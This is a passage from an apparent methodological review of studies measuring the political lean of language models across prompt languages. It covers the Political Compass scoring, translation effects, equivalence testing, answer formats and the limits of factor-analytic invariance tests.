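Other researchers let the model write a short opinion in the prompt language and use a second model, a classifier, to decide how strongly the text agrees with the statement. *Bias Beyond Borders* reports such scores for a DeepSeek model in 32 languages. The classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, is multiplied by 10 for strong agreement or 5 for mild agreement, with a minus sign for disagreement. The score for a language is the average over the 62 statements, and the paper interprets negative values as left or libertarian. A selection shows the range:

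| Prompt language | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | -2.49 | -3.35 to -1.59 |
| Persian | -2.17 | -3.00 to -1.30 |
| English | -1.10 | -2.07 to -0.04 |
| German | -0.71 | -1.58 to 0.16 |
| Spanish | -0.03 | -0.97 to 0.86 |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.52 to 2.17 |
| Xhosa | 2.02 | 1.21 to 2.75 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 1.88 to 3.32 |

The interval excludes zero in 14 of the 32 languages, but it is less clear what the scores measure. The published formula counts agreement as positive whatever the statement is about, and the paper describes no step that reverses the sign for left-wing statements. Without such a step, a high score in Zulu could simply reflect the model's tendency to agree in Zulu, or the classifier's tendency to detect agreement there.

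The translations are also doubtful. *Bias Beyond Borders* describes them as human-made but cites Helwe and colleagues, who used Google Translate. The instruction it prints for Turkmen is in Turkish and tells the model to answer in Turkish, although this may be a labelling error.

The same paper then alters the model's internal activations to make its answers more neutral, which reduces the Zulu score from 2.62 to 0.90. If the original score came from the classifier rather than the model's opinions, this intervention changed what the model says in Zulu to correct a measurement error.

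Some of the same researchers studied Pakistan in more detail in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025). They tested 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Three native speakers translated the statements into each language. The researchers used a classifier to convert each written opinion into one of the four options, then entered the results on the Political Compass website. GPT-4 Turbo's economic score was -2.38 in Urdu and +2.88 in Balochi, a gap of more than five points. For GPT-4o, the gap between the same two languages was about four points.

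Better translation does not help if the classifier is less accurate in some languages than in others, and Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be biased towards well-resourced languages. It had low confidence in 13 of Mistral 7B's 62 answers in English and in 36 of the 62 in Sindhi. The scoring rule turns this difference in confidence into a difference in political score. A strong disagreement counts as -9 at a confidence of 0.9 but as -5 at 0.5, and the conversion to four options may then record the weaker score as mild disagreement. The effect resembles a lower factor loading in Sindhi, because the same opinion has less influence on the score.

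The paper also reports its results inconsistently. One passage describes a shift towards the authoritarian right in Sindhi, while another describes the Sindhi answers as consistently libertarian-left. The same row of Balochi figures appears under two different models. The study gives good reason to test these languages, but it is weak evidence about which way the answers lean in each one.

The order of languages from left to right also differs between surveys. In Gurgurov and colleagues' data, nearly every model's answers in English are among its most left-libertarian, while answers in Persian often stay closer to the centre. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, answers in Persian are well to the left of those in English. The studies used different models and scoring rules, so neither result refutes the other, but nobody can yet say in general which languages make models more left-wing.

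### Five languages with nearly the same answers

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different questionnaire. Each model had to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Some versions of the statements were originals and others were translations. The researchers sorted the statements into eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, the welfare state and migration.

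Weeber and colleagues first checked whether the models gave consistent answers. Each model answered each statement 30 times in each of 72 combinations of wording and instruction, including paraphrases, negations, opposites and reversed answer options, for a total of 516,240 answers per model and language. A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation has no consistent opinion to compare across languages. The researchers kept the six of 15 models that passed at least half of the consistency tests on average: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

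The overall left-right stance in the other four languages did not differ significantly from that in English. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian were significantly more favourable to environmental protection than answers in English. In separate analyses of each model, only Command R, Aya 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed significant language differences, and only on environmental protection and the welfare state. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages.

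Separate training in each language could still produce similar answers by coincidence. To test this, Weeber and colleagues retrained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in English only, using 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos in seven English-speaking countries. They trained a left-wing version of each model to agree with the left-wing statements and disagree with the right-wing ones, and a right-wing version to do the reverse, so neither version could succeed simply by agreeing more often.

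The training moved answers in all five languages by similar amounts. Afterwards, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, while Llama 3.1 8B showed one, on the welfare state, after right-wing training. The share of usable answers fell more in French (from 98 to 87 percent) than in English (from 99 to 96 percent), so the comparison after training is less complete.

Gurgurov and colleagues found supporting evidence with a different method. They computed the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations for liberal and conservative English texts, and added it to the activations while the model answered the Political Compass Test. This shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French too. However, shifting the model in the liberal direction at the medium strength made about 33 of the 62 Turkish answers unusable.

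Both experiments make it likely that these models store political opinions in a form that several languages share, but they don't show that the languages start from the same position. In the factor model, a change in position that moves the answers equally in every language is evidence of equal loadings, but the intercepts could still differ.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, including in what their significance tests treat as the sample.

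| Study | Statements | Translation | Sample in the significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helwe and colleagues | Political Compass | Google Translate | Pairs of nationality and language |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Political Compass | Official versions | 11 wordings of the instruction |
| Weeber and colleagues | Voting advice applications | Originals and translations | The statements on each policy issue |

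The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues tested only five Western European languages, all with plenty of training text and all included in Gurgurov and colleagues' data. Across the seven models in that data, pairs of these five languages differed significantly in 23 percent of comparisons on the social axis and 14 percent on the economic axis, compared with 39 and 31 percent for all other pairs.

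Llama 3.1 8B is a useful check because both teams tested it in these five languages. Weeber and colleagues found no significant difference between languages on any issue before retraining. Gurgurov and colleagues found significant differences between four pairs of languages on the social axis and one pair on the economic axis. Four of these five differences involve French. The model gave no usable answer to about 16 of the 62 statements in French, so missing answers may have contributed to the differences.

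The kind of statement may also affect how much answers vary between languages. "The freer the market, the freer the people" is a slogan, and it is unclear what agreeing with it implies. A voting advice application usually asks about a specific policy, which leaves less room for interpretation. No study in this group gave the same models both kinds of statement in the same languages, so the effect is unknown. Answers to concrete statements can still vary by language. Weeber and colleagues report that *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2025) tested models on European political statements in English and German and found stronger opinions in German. Gurgurov and colleagues report that *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of German. A stronger opinion is not necessarily more left-wing, and a test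 that records only agreement or disagreement can miss differences in strength.

Machine translation cannot fully explain the differences between languages, because Gurgurov and colleagues also found many when they used the official versions, though these may contain loose translations too. In Weeber and colleagues' regression, models answered translated statements differently from statements in their original language, and country-specific statements differently from general ones. The first difference may reflect translation, but translated and original statements may also differ in subject. Experiments with several independent translations of the same statement can separate the effects of translation and subject.

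There is only weak evidence that the inconsistent models Weeber and colleagues screened out caused the large differences between languages, though a model that answers partly at random will produce different scores in different languages. They rejected Mistral 7B and kept Mixtral 8x7B, but in Helwe and colleagues' data the average distance across languages was smaller for Mistral (2.19) than for Mixtral (2.89). The comparison is rough because the two models completed different sets of languages.

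The choice of statistical test probably matters more. Gurgurov and colleagues kept the statements fixed and varied only the instruction, which changes a score very little, so even a small gap between languages becomes statistically significant. For each policy issue, Weeber and colleagues compared the statements' scores in one language with their scores in the others, treating them as separate samples. A model's stance varies widely from one statement to the next, which can hide a gap between languages.

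Suppose a model answers 38 welfare statements on a scale from -1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between statements, and scores every statement about 0.1 further left in French. If an analyst treats the two languages as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{38}} \approx 0.14$$

and a gap of 0.1 is far from significant. If the analyst instead compares each statement with its own translation, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1 / √38, or about 0.016. The same gap is now six standard errors from zero.

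Weeber and colleagues' regression uses each wording separately, so it should be more sensitive. But it includes interactions between model and language, with Mixtral as the reference model. Under the usual coding, its main language coefficients describe only Mixtral, not the average of the six models. The regression did find significant language effects within some of the other models.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equivalence

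A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. If the data would not be surprising, the difference may be zero, or the test may be too imprecise to detect it. To show that two scores are equivalent, a researcher has to rule out every difference large enough to matter.

The Spanish score in *Bias Beyond Borders* is -0.03, close to neutral, but its 95 percent interval runs from -0.97 to 0.86. The data are therefore also compatible with a true score of -0.9, which is nearly as far left as the English estimate of -1.10. The English interval just excludes zero and the Spanish interval includes it, but this does not establish a difference between the two languages, because each interval compares one language's score with zero rather than with the other score.

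The gap between the two scores is 1.07 points. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.52 for English and 0.47 for Spanish. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.47^2} \approx 0.70$$

and its 95 percent interval runs from about -0.3 to 2.4. The gap is not significant, yet it could be more than two points. Since both languages use the same 62 statements, a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval.

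An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice. The scores count as equivalent at the 5 percent level only if the 90 percent interval for the difference $d$ lies entirely within the margin:

$$-\delta < \hat d - 1.645\,SE \quad \text{and} \quad \hat d + 1.645\,SE < \delta$$

For English and Spanish, this interval runs from about -0.1 to 2.2, so the data would show equivalence only if a difference of more than two points were considered unimportant. Showing equivalence within half a point would require a standard error below 0.30, even if the two averages were identical. An unpaired analysis would need about 330 statements of the same kind to achieve this.

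Weeber and colleagues' finding that language differences are small may well be right, but they did not report an equivalence test. They have the data for one, with 239 statements in five parallel versions. They would need to choose an equivalence margin for each policy issue and compare each statement with its own translations.

The opposite mistake is to treat a count of significant differences as a measure of their size. In Gurgurov and colleagues' charts, the smaller Aya Expanse model's scores spread over several quadrants, while the larger model's scores for nearly all languages cluster tightly on the libertarian left. Yet the number of language pairs that differ significantly on the social axis is 28 for the smaller model and 53 for the larger one. They suggest that larger models develop ideologies that vary more finely between languages. A simpler explanation is that a larger model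 answers more consistently when the instruction changes, so the test can detect smaller gaps.

Even a successful equivalence test would apply only to the scores, because a loose translation can also hide a real difference in position.

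## Experiments that separate language from translation, wording and answer format

When researchers switch a questionnaire from English to Spanish, they change the language, the translation and the wording of the answer options at once. Two studies from the autumn of 2026, both using the Political Compass Test, partly separate these changes. Levy Yeyati and colleagues kept the language fixed and changed the translation. Debevc and colleagues kept one translation per language and varied the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options.

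### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. They sent every statement as a separate request, so no answer could influence the next. They left some randomness in the replies so that they could measure how much the answers varied between runs. Of 3,720 planned answers, 3,711 were usable, so missing answers hardly affect the results.

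The economic coordinates were as follows, with lower numbers further left.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -5.65 | -3.53 | -0.87 |
| GPT-4o | -5.68 | -5.75 | -6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | -5.71 | -5.81 | -7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | -6.28 | -6.28 | -5.96 |
| Mistral Large | -4.87 | -6.59 | -6.18 |

Every placement is left of centre on economics, and all are on the libertarian side of the social axis except GPT-3.5 in French, which has a social coordinate of +0.31.

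To measure a shift, the researchers compared each statement with its own translation:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q}\left(\bar w_{q,\text{Spanish}} - \bar w_{q,\text{English}}\right)$$

Here $\bar w_q$ is the average weight of the model's answers to statement $q$, and $c$ is the divisor from the scoring formula, whose constants cancel out. The sum includes only statements with usable answers in both languages, so a missing answer cannot create a difference.

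No language changed every model's scores in the same way. GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right on economics in French than in English, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left. An evaluator therefore couldn't correct the French scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues then checked whether a few statements were responsible for each shift. They drew 18 statements with replacement from the 18 economic statements, so that some could appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the shift. They repeated this 10,000 times. If a single statement had produced the whole shift, about 36 percent of the draws would omit it and show no shift, so the resulting interval would include zero. An interval that excludes zero means that the shift is spread over several statements. They do not treat this interval as an ordinary margin of error, because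 the Political Compass is a fixed list and not a random sample of possible questions.

Thirteen of the 30 shifts had a 90 percent interval that excluded zero. Those whose 95 percent interval also excluded zero were all more than twice as large as their standard deviation across runs, so chance variation in the replies is unlikely to have caused them.

A shift close to zero can hide changes in individual answers. Qwen-2.5's economic coordinate was the same in Spanish and English, but the 95 percent interval for the shift ran from -0.69 to +0.69, so some answers must have changed and cancelled each other out. GPT-4o's estimated shift for French was -0.94, with an interval from -3.69 to +2.13.

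### New translations, paraphrases and another test

To see whether the official translations caused the shifts, Levy Yeyati and colleagues had DeepL, a machine translation service, retranslate the English statements. The new Spanish version differed from the official one in 55 of the 62 statements. They made the paraphrased versions by having DeepL translate each questionnaire into German and back, which changed 53 English, 57 Spanish and 59 French statements.

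The table gives the economic shift from English to Spanish under each version. Bold marks shifts whose 90 percent interval excludes zero.

| Model | Official | Machine translation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **+2.13** | **+2.66** | -0.03 |
| GPT-4o | -0.06 | -0.63 | **-1.91** |
| GPT-5.2 | -0.09 | +0.25 | **-1.03** |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | **-1.47** |
| Mistral Large | **-1.72** | -1.19 | **-1.56** |

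Machine translation did not change the broad pattern. Across both axes and all language pairs, 12 of the 13 shifts kept their direction and passed the resampling check again. The economic shifts from English to Spanish correlated at 0.94 between the two versions, but that figure rests on only five models and falls to about 0.79 without GPT-3.5.

An audit of the official Spanish version supports the same conclusion. Before looking at any answers, the researchers flagged ten statements whose meaning had changed in translation. These accounted for 17 percent of the total movement on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social axis, not much more than their share of the questionnaire. Excluding them did not reverse any Spanish shift that had passed the resampling check.

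Loose translation in the official versions is therefore not the main cause of the shifts. But retranslation can't rule out effects common to all Spanish versions, such as the associations of words like "market" or "authority" in Spanish-language politics. The new versions also changed only the statements and kept the same protocol, so any effect of the Spanish instructions or answer options would have remained.

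The paraphrases had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish disappeared, and the other four models now all scored further left in Spanish than in English. Much of this probably comes from the English baseline moving right, which makes Spanish look further left even when the Spanish answers stay the same. Rewording the English statements moved the economic coordinate of four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as large as most of the differences between languages. Some of the paraphrases may also differ in meaning from the original statements, because they were translated into German and back.

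Finally, the researchers used the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRlabs. This second test is hardly better validated than the first, and Röttger and colleagues had noted that the same site offers a quiz on which Greek god the visitor resembles. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left on economics in Spanish, while GPT-3.5's rightward shift did not recur. Both tests showed differences between languages, but often for different models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) also found that the measured lean depends on the instrument.

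### How Mistral Large changed rank

Five models make ten pairs on each axis. Compared with the English order, four pairs reversed in Spanish on each axis. In French, four reversed on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Some of these reversals mean little. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis, so their order could change from one run to the next.

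The four economic reversals in Spanish all involve Mistral Large, the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Its shift of 1.72 points corresponds to moving its answers to four or five economic statements one option to the left. The table gives its distance from each other model, and positive numbers mean that Mistral Large is further right. The last column adds the machine-translation shifts to the English coordinates.

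| Compared with | English | Official Spanish | Machine Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.78 | -3.06 | -3.06 |
| GPT-4o | +0.81 | -0.84 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.84 | -0.78 | -0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +1.41 | -0.31 | -0.38 |

Based on the published variances across runs, the English gaps are 3.5 to 4.2 times their standard errors. In official Spanish, three of the four gaps are at least four times their standard errors, but the gap to Qwen-2.5 is only 2.4 times its standard error, which is weak evidence with four runs.

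Using the machine translation reduced Mistral Large's shift from 1.72 to 1.19 points, with a 95 percent interval of -3.13 to +1.06. This drop of about half a point is too small to show that the official translation created the shift. The machine translation also made GPT-4o the most left-wing model in Spanish.

The paraphrased version weakens the case further. Mistral Large still shifted left by 1.56 points, but GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 shifted by similar amounts, so its position relative to them barely changed. The best-supported reversal is the one against GPT-3.5, at about three points in both Spanish versions and more than five in both French versions.

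### When unequal items can reverse an order

Unequal intercepts and loadings can move two models' scores and change the distance between them, but under fairly general conditions they cannot reverse their order. Suppose that

- a single position, $\theta$, underlies all the answers on an axis
- each model has the same $\theta$ in every language
- the expected contribution of every statement to the score rises with $\theta$ in every language
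- two models with the same $\theta$ have the same expected answers in a given language.

Let $f_{ql}(\theta)$ be the expected contribution of statement $q$ in language $l$. It may differ between languages in any way that respects the third condition. If model B is to the right of model A, so that $\theta_B > \theta_A$, the difference between their expected scores in language $l$ is

$$S_{Bl} - S_{Al} = \sum_q \left[f_{ql}(\theta_B) - f_{ql}(\theta_A)\right] > 0$$

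because every term in the sum is positive. In the linear factor model, $f_{ql}(\theta) = \nu_{ql} + \lambda_{ql}\theta$, and the difference becomes

$$S_{Bl} - S_{Al} = (\theta_B - \theta_A)\sum_q \lambda_{ql}$$

The intercepts $\nu_{ql}$ cancel because a translation that shifts answers to the right does so equally for both models. The loadings $\lambda_{ql}$ change the size of the gap but not its sign. Even if a translator accidentally reversed the meaning of a statement, the order of the models would stay the same as long as the other loadings outweighed that statement's loading.

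This is a special case of a familiar result in test theory. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) lists the usual premises: a single dimension, answers that are independent given the position, and item scores that tend to rise with the position. Under such premises, the probability of reaching at least a given total score does not fall as the position rises. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) traces this property to 1997 work by Hemker and colleagues. Comparing averages doesn't require the independence premise, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

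If two models switch order by more than noise can explain, at least one of the four conditions must fail. If the third condition holds, the remaining possible explanations are that the models' positions vary by language, that more than one dimension underlies the axis, or that some items function differently for particular models.

Only the first of these would mean that the model's politics differ for users of different languages. When an axis combines two dimensions, translation alone can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the economic axis combines redistribution and regulation. Model A is at -2 on redistribution and 0 on regulation, and model B is at -1 on both. If the English version gives redistribution a loading of 0.8 and regulation 0.4, A scores -1.6 and B scores -1.2. If the Spanish version swaps the loadings, A scores -0.8 and B still scores -1.2. A is then further left than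 B in English but further right in Spanish, although neither model's positions have changed.

GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish is plausibly specific to that model. The shift appeared in two Spanish versions of the Political Compass but not in the paraphrase or IDRlabs, which would be expected if the model reacted unusually to certain wordings. In French, its economic score shifted right by between 2.6 and 5.6 points in all three versions of the Political Compass. Wording is a less likely explanation for that shift, but it could still come from a general tendency, such as agreeing more often in French.

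A stable ranking, however, is weak evidence that scores are comparable across languages, because two models can keep the same order in every language even when the items are badly non-invariant.

### Three hundred ways of asking

The noise in these comparisons includes only the variation between repeated runs of one prompt. Debevc and colleagues measured how much the scores change when the prompt changes. They tested eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, in 14 languages.

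Each test combined one option from each of eight factors, such as the language, the wording of the instruction, the labels of the answer options and their order. The researchers drew 300 of the 134,400 possible combinations with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of trials evenly over every factor, so each language came up about 21 times. They repeated this at each of three levels of numerical precision, once without a political role and once for each of five assigned roles, for a total of 5,400 tests per model.

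They did not ask the models to write an answer. After each prompt, they read off the probabilities that the model gave to the four answer labels and calculated the expected coordinate. They could then split the variance of a coordinate $C$ over prompts $s$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}[C] = \underbrace{E_s\left[\text{Var}(C \mid s)\right]}_{\text{uncertainty within a prompt}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_s\left(E[C \mid s]\right)}_{\text{differences between prompts}}$$

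The first part is large when a model spreads its probability over several options, and the second when the model's expected coordinate depends on how the researcher asks. An analysis of variance further splits the second part into a share for each factor and a remainder. Repeated runs of a single prompt capture only the first part, so the standard errors for Mistral Large's reversals understate the uncertainty about what another team would find with a different instruction.

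In the four largest models, always choosing the most probable answer removed the uncertainty within each prompt but made the coordinate more sensitive to small changes of wording, and total volatility stayed about the same.

Language was among the most influential factors, and its effects often had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.8 points. If the effects of 14 languages are normally distributed, the leftmost and rightmost languages are on average 3.4 standard deviations apart, or about 1.7 to 2.7 points. This is compatible with the shifts of one to two points that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found in newer models, and it exceeds the 1.4-point range across their five models on economics in English.

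These shares also depend on which languages and models the researchers include. If Amayuelas and colleagues had used more similar languages or more varied models in their free-text study, language's lead over model choice would have been smaller.

### Forced choices and written answers

Early criticism of the Political Compass as a test for models focused on its answer format. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested models without instructing them to choose an answer. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most valid answers, but only for about three quarters of the statements. Small changes in the instruction also changed the results. GPT-3.5's coordinates moved from (-1.5, -1.9) when the researchers asked how it "perceives" a statement to (-3.2, -4.4) when they asked it to "state" its opinion.

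They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write short opinion pieces that took a clear stance, and had another model classify the pieces. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but disagreed in writing. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

On the social axis, 85 percent of the changes for GPT-3.5 and 69 percent for Mistral 7B were towards the libertarian side. This need not reflect ideology. According to Debevc and colleagues, agreement counts in one direction on 31 of the 43 social statements and in the other direction on 12. If agreement is authoritarian on the larger group, switching from "agree" to "disagree" on a randomly chosen social statement would produce a libertarian change 72 percent of the time. On the economic axis, two thirds or more of the changes were to the right, but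 with at most 18 statements per model, that could be chance.

Researchers still disagree about how the answer format shifts the results. Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer in English before classifying it on the four-point scale. With ordinary chat replies, coordinates were 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than with direct scoring, though the intervals included zero. When the Qwen models reasoned at length first, the differences were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two formats. *GYROval* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in research on cultural values, where studies have found that free answers strengthen, weaken or barely change the measured effects.

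*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left-wing lean itself may be an artefact, because a forced choice rules out a balanced answer. The model it tested mostly listed several points of view when completing open-ended sentences. This is a sound objection to the claim that models volunteer left-wing opinions. But it doesn't explain why the forced answers of so many models fall on the same side, and in the chat test by Debevc and colleagues, being able to hedge did not move the models closer to the centre.

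Changing the format can also reorder models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score on ambiguous multiple-choice questions, at 16.4 percent, and the lowest when it answered freely, at 1.4 percent. This is partly because abstentions, which the scoring counts as unbiased, were more common in free answers. The argument about rankings across languages also applies to formats, because differences in how readily models abstain are enough to reverse their order.

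Other evidence suggests that models are fairly consistent. *MillStone* (2025) cites research from 2024 in which large models gave similar value judgements across languages, paraphrases and types of question, and were sometimes more consistent than people. Scores on the compass can still shift substantially. In the data of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers to the original and paraphrased English statements correlated at 0.94. Even with a correlation this high, several economic answers could move by a step, and each step changes the economic score by about 0.37 points.

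In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained four small models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral, such as summaries of scientific papers. The models' test scores shifted significantly in most cases, about as often after neutral text as after political text. The wording of the instruction also affected scores, while settings such as the sampling temperature had almost no effect. A score change after training on neutral text is poor evidence that a model's politics changed, and the same caution applies when a score changes after a switch of language.

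### What the scoring rule does with answers that ignore the statements

Some answers have little to do with what a statement says, but the scoring rule still gives them a political coordinate. The Political Compass describes left and right as essentially a measure of economics, yet its economic axis has only 18 statements, while its social axis has 43. Each economic statement therefore carries more weight, so a loose translation of one can distort its axis score more than twice as much as a loose translation of a social statement.

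Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model answering at random has an average position at the centre of the compass, with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. The standard deviations are therefore about 2.0 and 1.2 points. Nearly a third of such a model's attempts would land more than two points from the economic centre, but it would look moderate to a researcher who averaged many attempts.

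For example, the smallest Gemma model scored near the centre whatever political role the researchers assigned it. Exactly half of its answers on each axis pointed left or libertarian, as expected from random answers. It also chose one of the two "strongly" options nearly 80 percent of the time, whereas a true moderate would choose the milder ones. In the largest Gemma model, about 70 percent of the answers pointed left or libertarian, so the lean in larger models reflects a consistent response to the statements.

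GPT-3.5's position in French, (-0.87, +0.31), is close to the centre, but random answering does not explain it. The model's social score had a variance of 0.014 across the four runs, about a hundredth of what random answers would produce, and its answers to the official and machine-translated French statements correlated at 0.83.

A preference for the first option is a different problem, because it moves the score in a fixed direction. The social score of +4.36 that Debevc and colleagues give for constant strong disagreement has the right size but appears to have the wrong sign. In their chat tests, telling models to accept each statement's premise made them agree more and moved all 12 model variants in the authoritarian direction. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested became more libertarian when they switched to disagreeing. Constant strong disagreement should therefore score as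 libertarian, and constant strong agreement as authoritarian. The uniform Thai answers in the survey by Helwe and colleagues would then look libertarian.

To remove position effects, Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of the options, reversing the order of the answers, the order of the labels, both or neither. A model that always picks the first position then chooses "strongly disagree" half the time and "strongly agree" the other half, so its average is at the centre of the scale. Levy Yeyati and colleagues always used low numbers for disagreement, so a stronger preference for low numbers in one language could have contributed to the shifts they found.

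The four arrangements of the answer options do not remove a tendency to agree with any statement, because a model with that tendency can choose "agree" wherever the option appears. Agreement counts as authoritarian for 31 of the social statements and as the opposite for 12, so a model that agrees more readily in one language will look more authoritarian in that language. The economic statements divide evenly, nine to nine, so the same tendency largely cancels out.

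The social axis also records left-wing authoritarianism poorly. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as left-wing authoritarians, about three quarters of the economic answers moved left, but the social answers moved in the authoritarian direction only about half the time, no more than chance. For example, the largest Gemma model rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The test scores that answer as libertarian, though an authoritarian socialist might well give it.

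Debevc and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the models' training or the choice of statements. If the statements are the cause, the test is least suited to post-communist countries, where surveys found that culturally conservative citizens often lean left on economics.

### Drift or a different position

Debevc and colleagues interpret the differences between languages as drift. In their view, a model applies much the same political map in every language, and translations and language-specific word probabilities shift the coordinates slightly. Their main evidence is that, in nearly every language, a model assigned the role of a left-wing libertarian gave answers closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one. The shifts also did not follow the amount of training text, as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the scores about as much as French or German.

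The order of the roles is a weak test because the roles are so far apart. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an economic coordinate of -7.4 when playing a Marxist and +6.9 when playing a supporter of laissez-faire. A language effect of a point or two cannot reorder positions 14 points apart, but it could easily reorder the five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested. This explains how one study can find a stable order and the other repeated reversals. Roles that differ only slightly, such as a moderate and a committed social democrat, would be a harder test.

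Roles played by a single model also share its peculiarities. If a model responds oddly to a certain Spanish phrase, it may do so in every role, which would leave the ranking of the roles unchanged. Such responses differ between models, so they can reverse the ranking of two models.

The roles test how well a model follows instructions, whereas users mostly see its default behaviour. A model told to be a Marxist can draw on the same doctrine in any language. Without a role, it has no such guide, and its default position could really be further left in one language even if it plays every role equally well in all of them. Under the ranking argument, the order of roles should stay the same if positions are fixed and only the items vary, but it would also stay the same if the default position changed moderately.

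If drift came only from measurement, a language should shift every role either by the same amount, as with unequal intercepts, or in proportion to its distance from some point, as with unequal loadings. The researchers analysed each role separately and did not report a test of this. They also used only one version of the statements per language, so they could not separate a faulty translation from other effects of the language. The machine translations of Levy Yeyati and colleagues partly address this second problem, and they suggest that most of the larger shifts do not come from one faulty translation, at least in Spanish and French.

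Neither study crossed language with country in its main design. Debevc and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing several countries that share a language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues came closest in their side experiment with Argentine political identities. Qwen-2.5 had seemed almost unaffected by language when the prompt gave no identity, but it showed clear shifts between languages under four of the five identities. Its steady scores without an identity therefore did not guarantee that it would answer alike in the three languages once the prompt referred to a particular country's politics.

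## Whether models' answers have a common structure that can be compared

Political scientists define ideology by the pattern of a person's positions rather than by distance from a neutral point. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction and criticises research on chatbots for ignoring half a century of work on measuring ideology. Invariance testing looks for such patterns in several groups at once, so it could show whether a shift in models' answers between English and French comes from a few items that behave differently from the rest.

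Levy Yeyati and colleagues state that they did not run a full test of this kind. A limited search of research preprints found no multiple-group factor analysis of models' answers to political statements, and no study of differential item functioning in them. Most evidence on the structure of models' answers comes from personality tests, workplace surveys and exam questions, so it applies to politics only by analogy.

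The main obstacle is having too few respondents. Factor models use differences between respondents to identify which items belong together. A national survey may have 1,000 people who disagree about taxes and trade unions, but a language model that completes the questionnaire is only one respondent.

### Five models and 62 statements

Of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, 61 count towards one of the two axes. A factor model with these two dimensions has a loading, an intercept and an error variance for each of these 61 statements, plus a correlation between the axes, which makes 184 parameters per language. For three languages, the model therefore has 552 parameters at the configural level, 434 at the metric level and 316 at the scalar level.

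After averaging over runs, Levy Yeyati and colleagues had 5 × 61 = 305 answers per language, which is more than the 184 parameters. But the analyst has to estimate the loadings from the 1,891 variances and covariances of the items, and five respondents can differ from their own average in only four independent ways. The table of observed covariances, $S$, therefore has a determinant of zero. The usual measure of misfit is

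$$F = \ln|\Sigma| + \text{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) - \ln|S| - P$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table that the factor model implies and $P$ is the number of items. When $|S|$ is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and $F$ has no finite value. The chi-square test, the CFI and the RMSEA all depend on $F$, so the analyst cannot calculate any of them. At least 62 models would have to answer in each language before $|S|$ could be positive.

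A shorter questionnaire would avoid this problem, but correlations between items would still be very imprecise with only a few models. If two items correlate at 0.5 across five models, the 95 percent interval for the true correlation runs from about -0.68 to 0.96. With 50 models, it would run from 0.26 to 0.68.

The standard analysis also assumes that each group contains different respondents. In a multilingual test, the same models answer in every language, so a model that gives an unusual answer to a statement in English may do so in French as well. Psychologists who test the same people repeatedly handle this by letting an item's errors correlate between occasions. For 61 items in three languages, that would add another 183 parameters.

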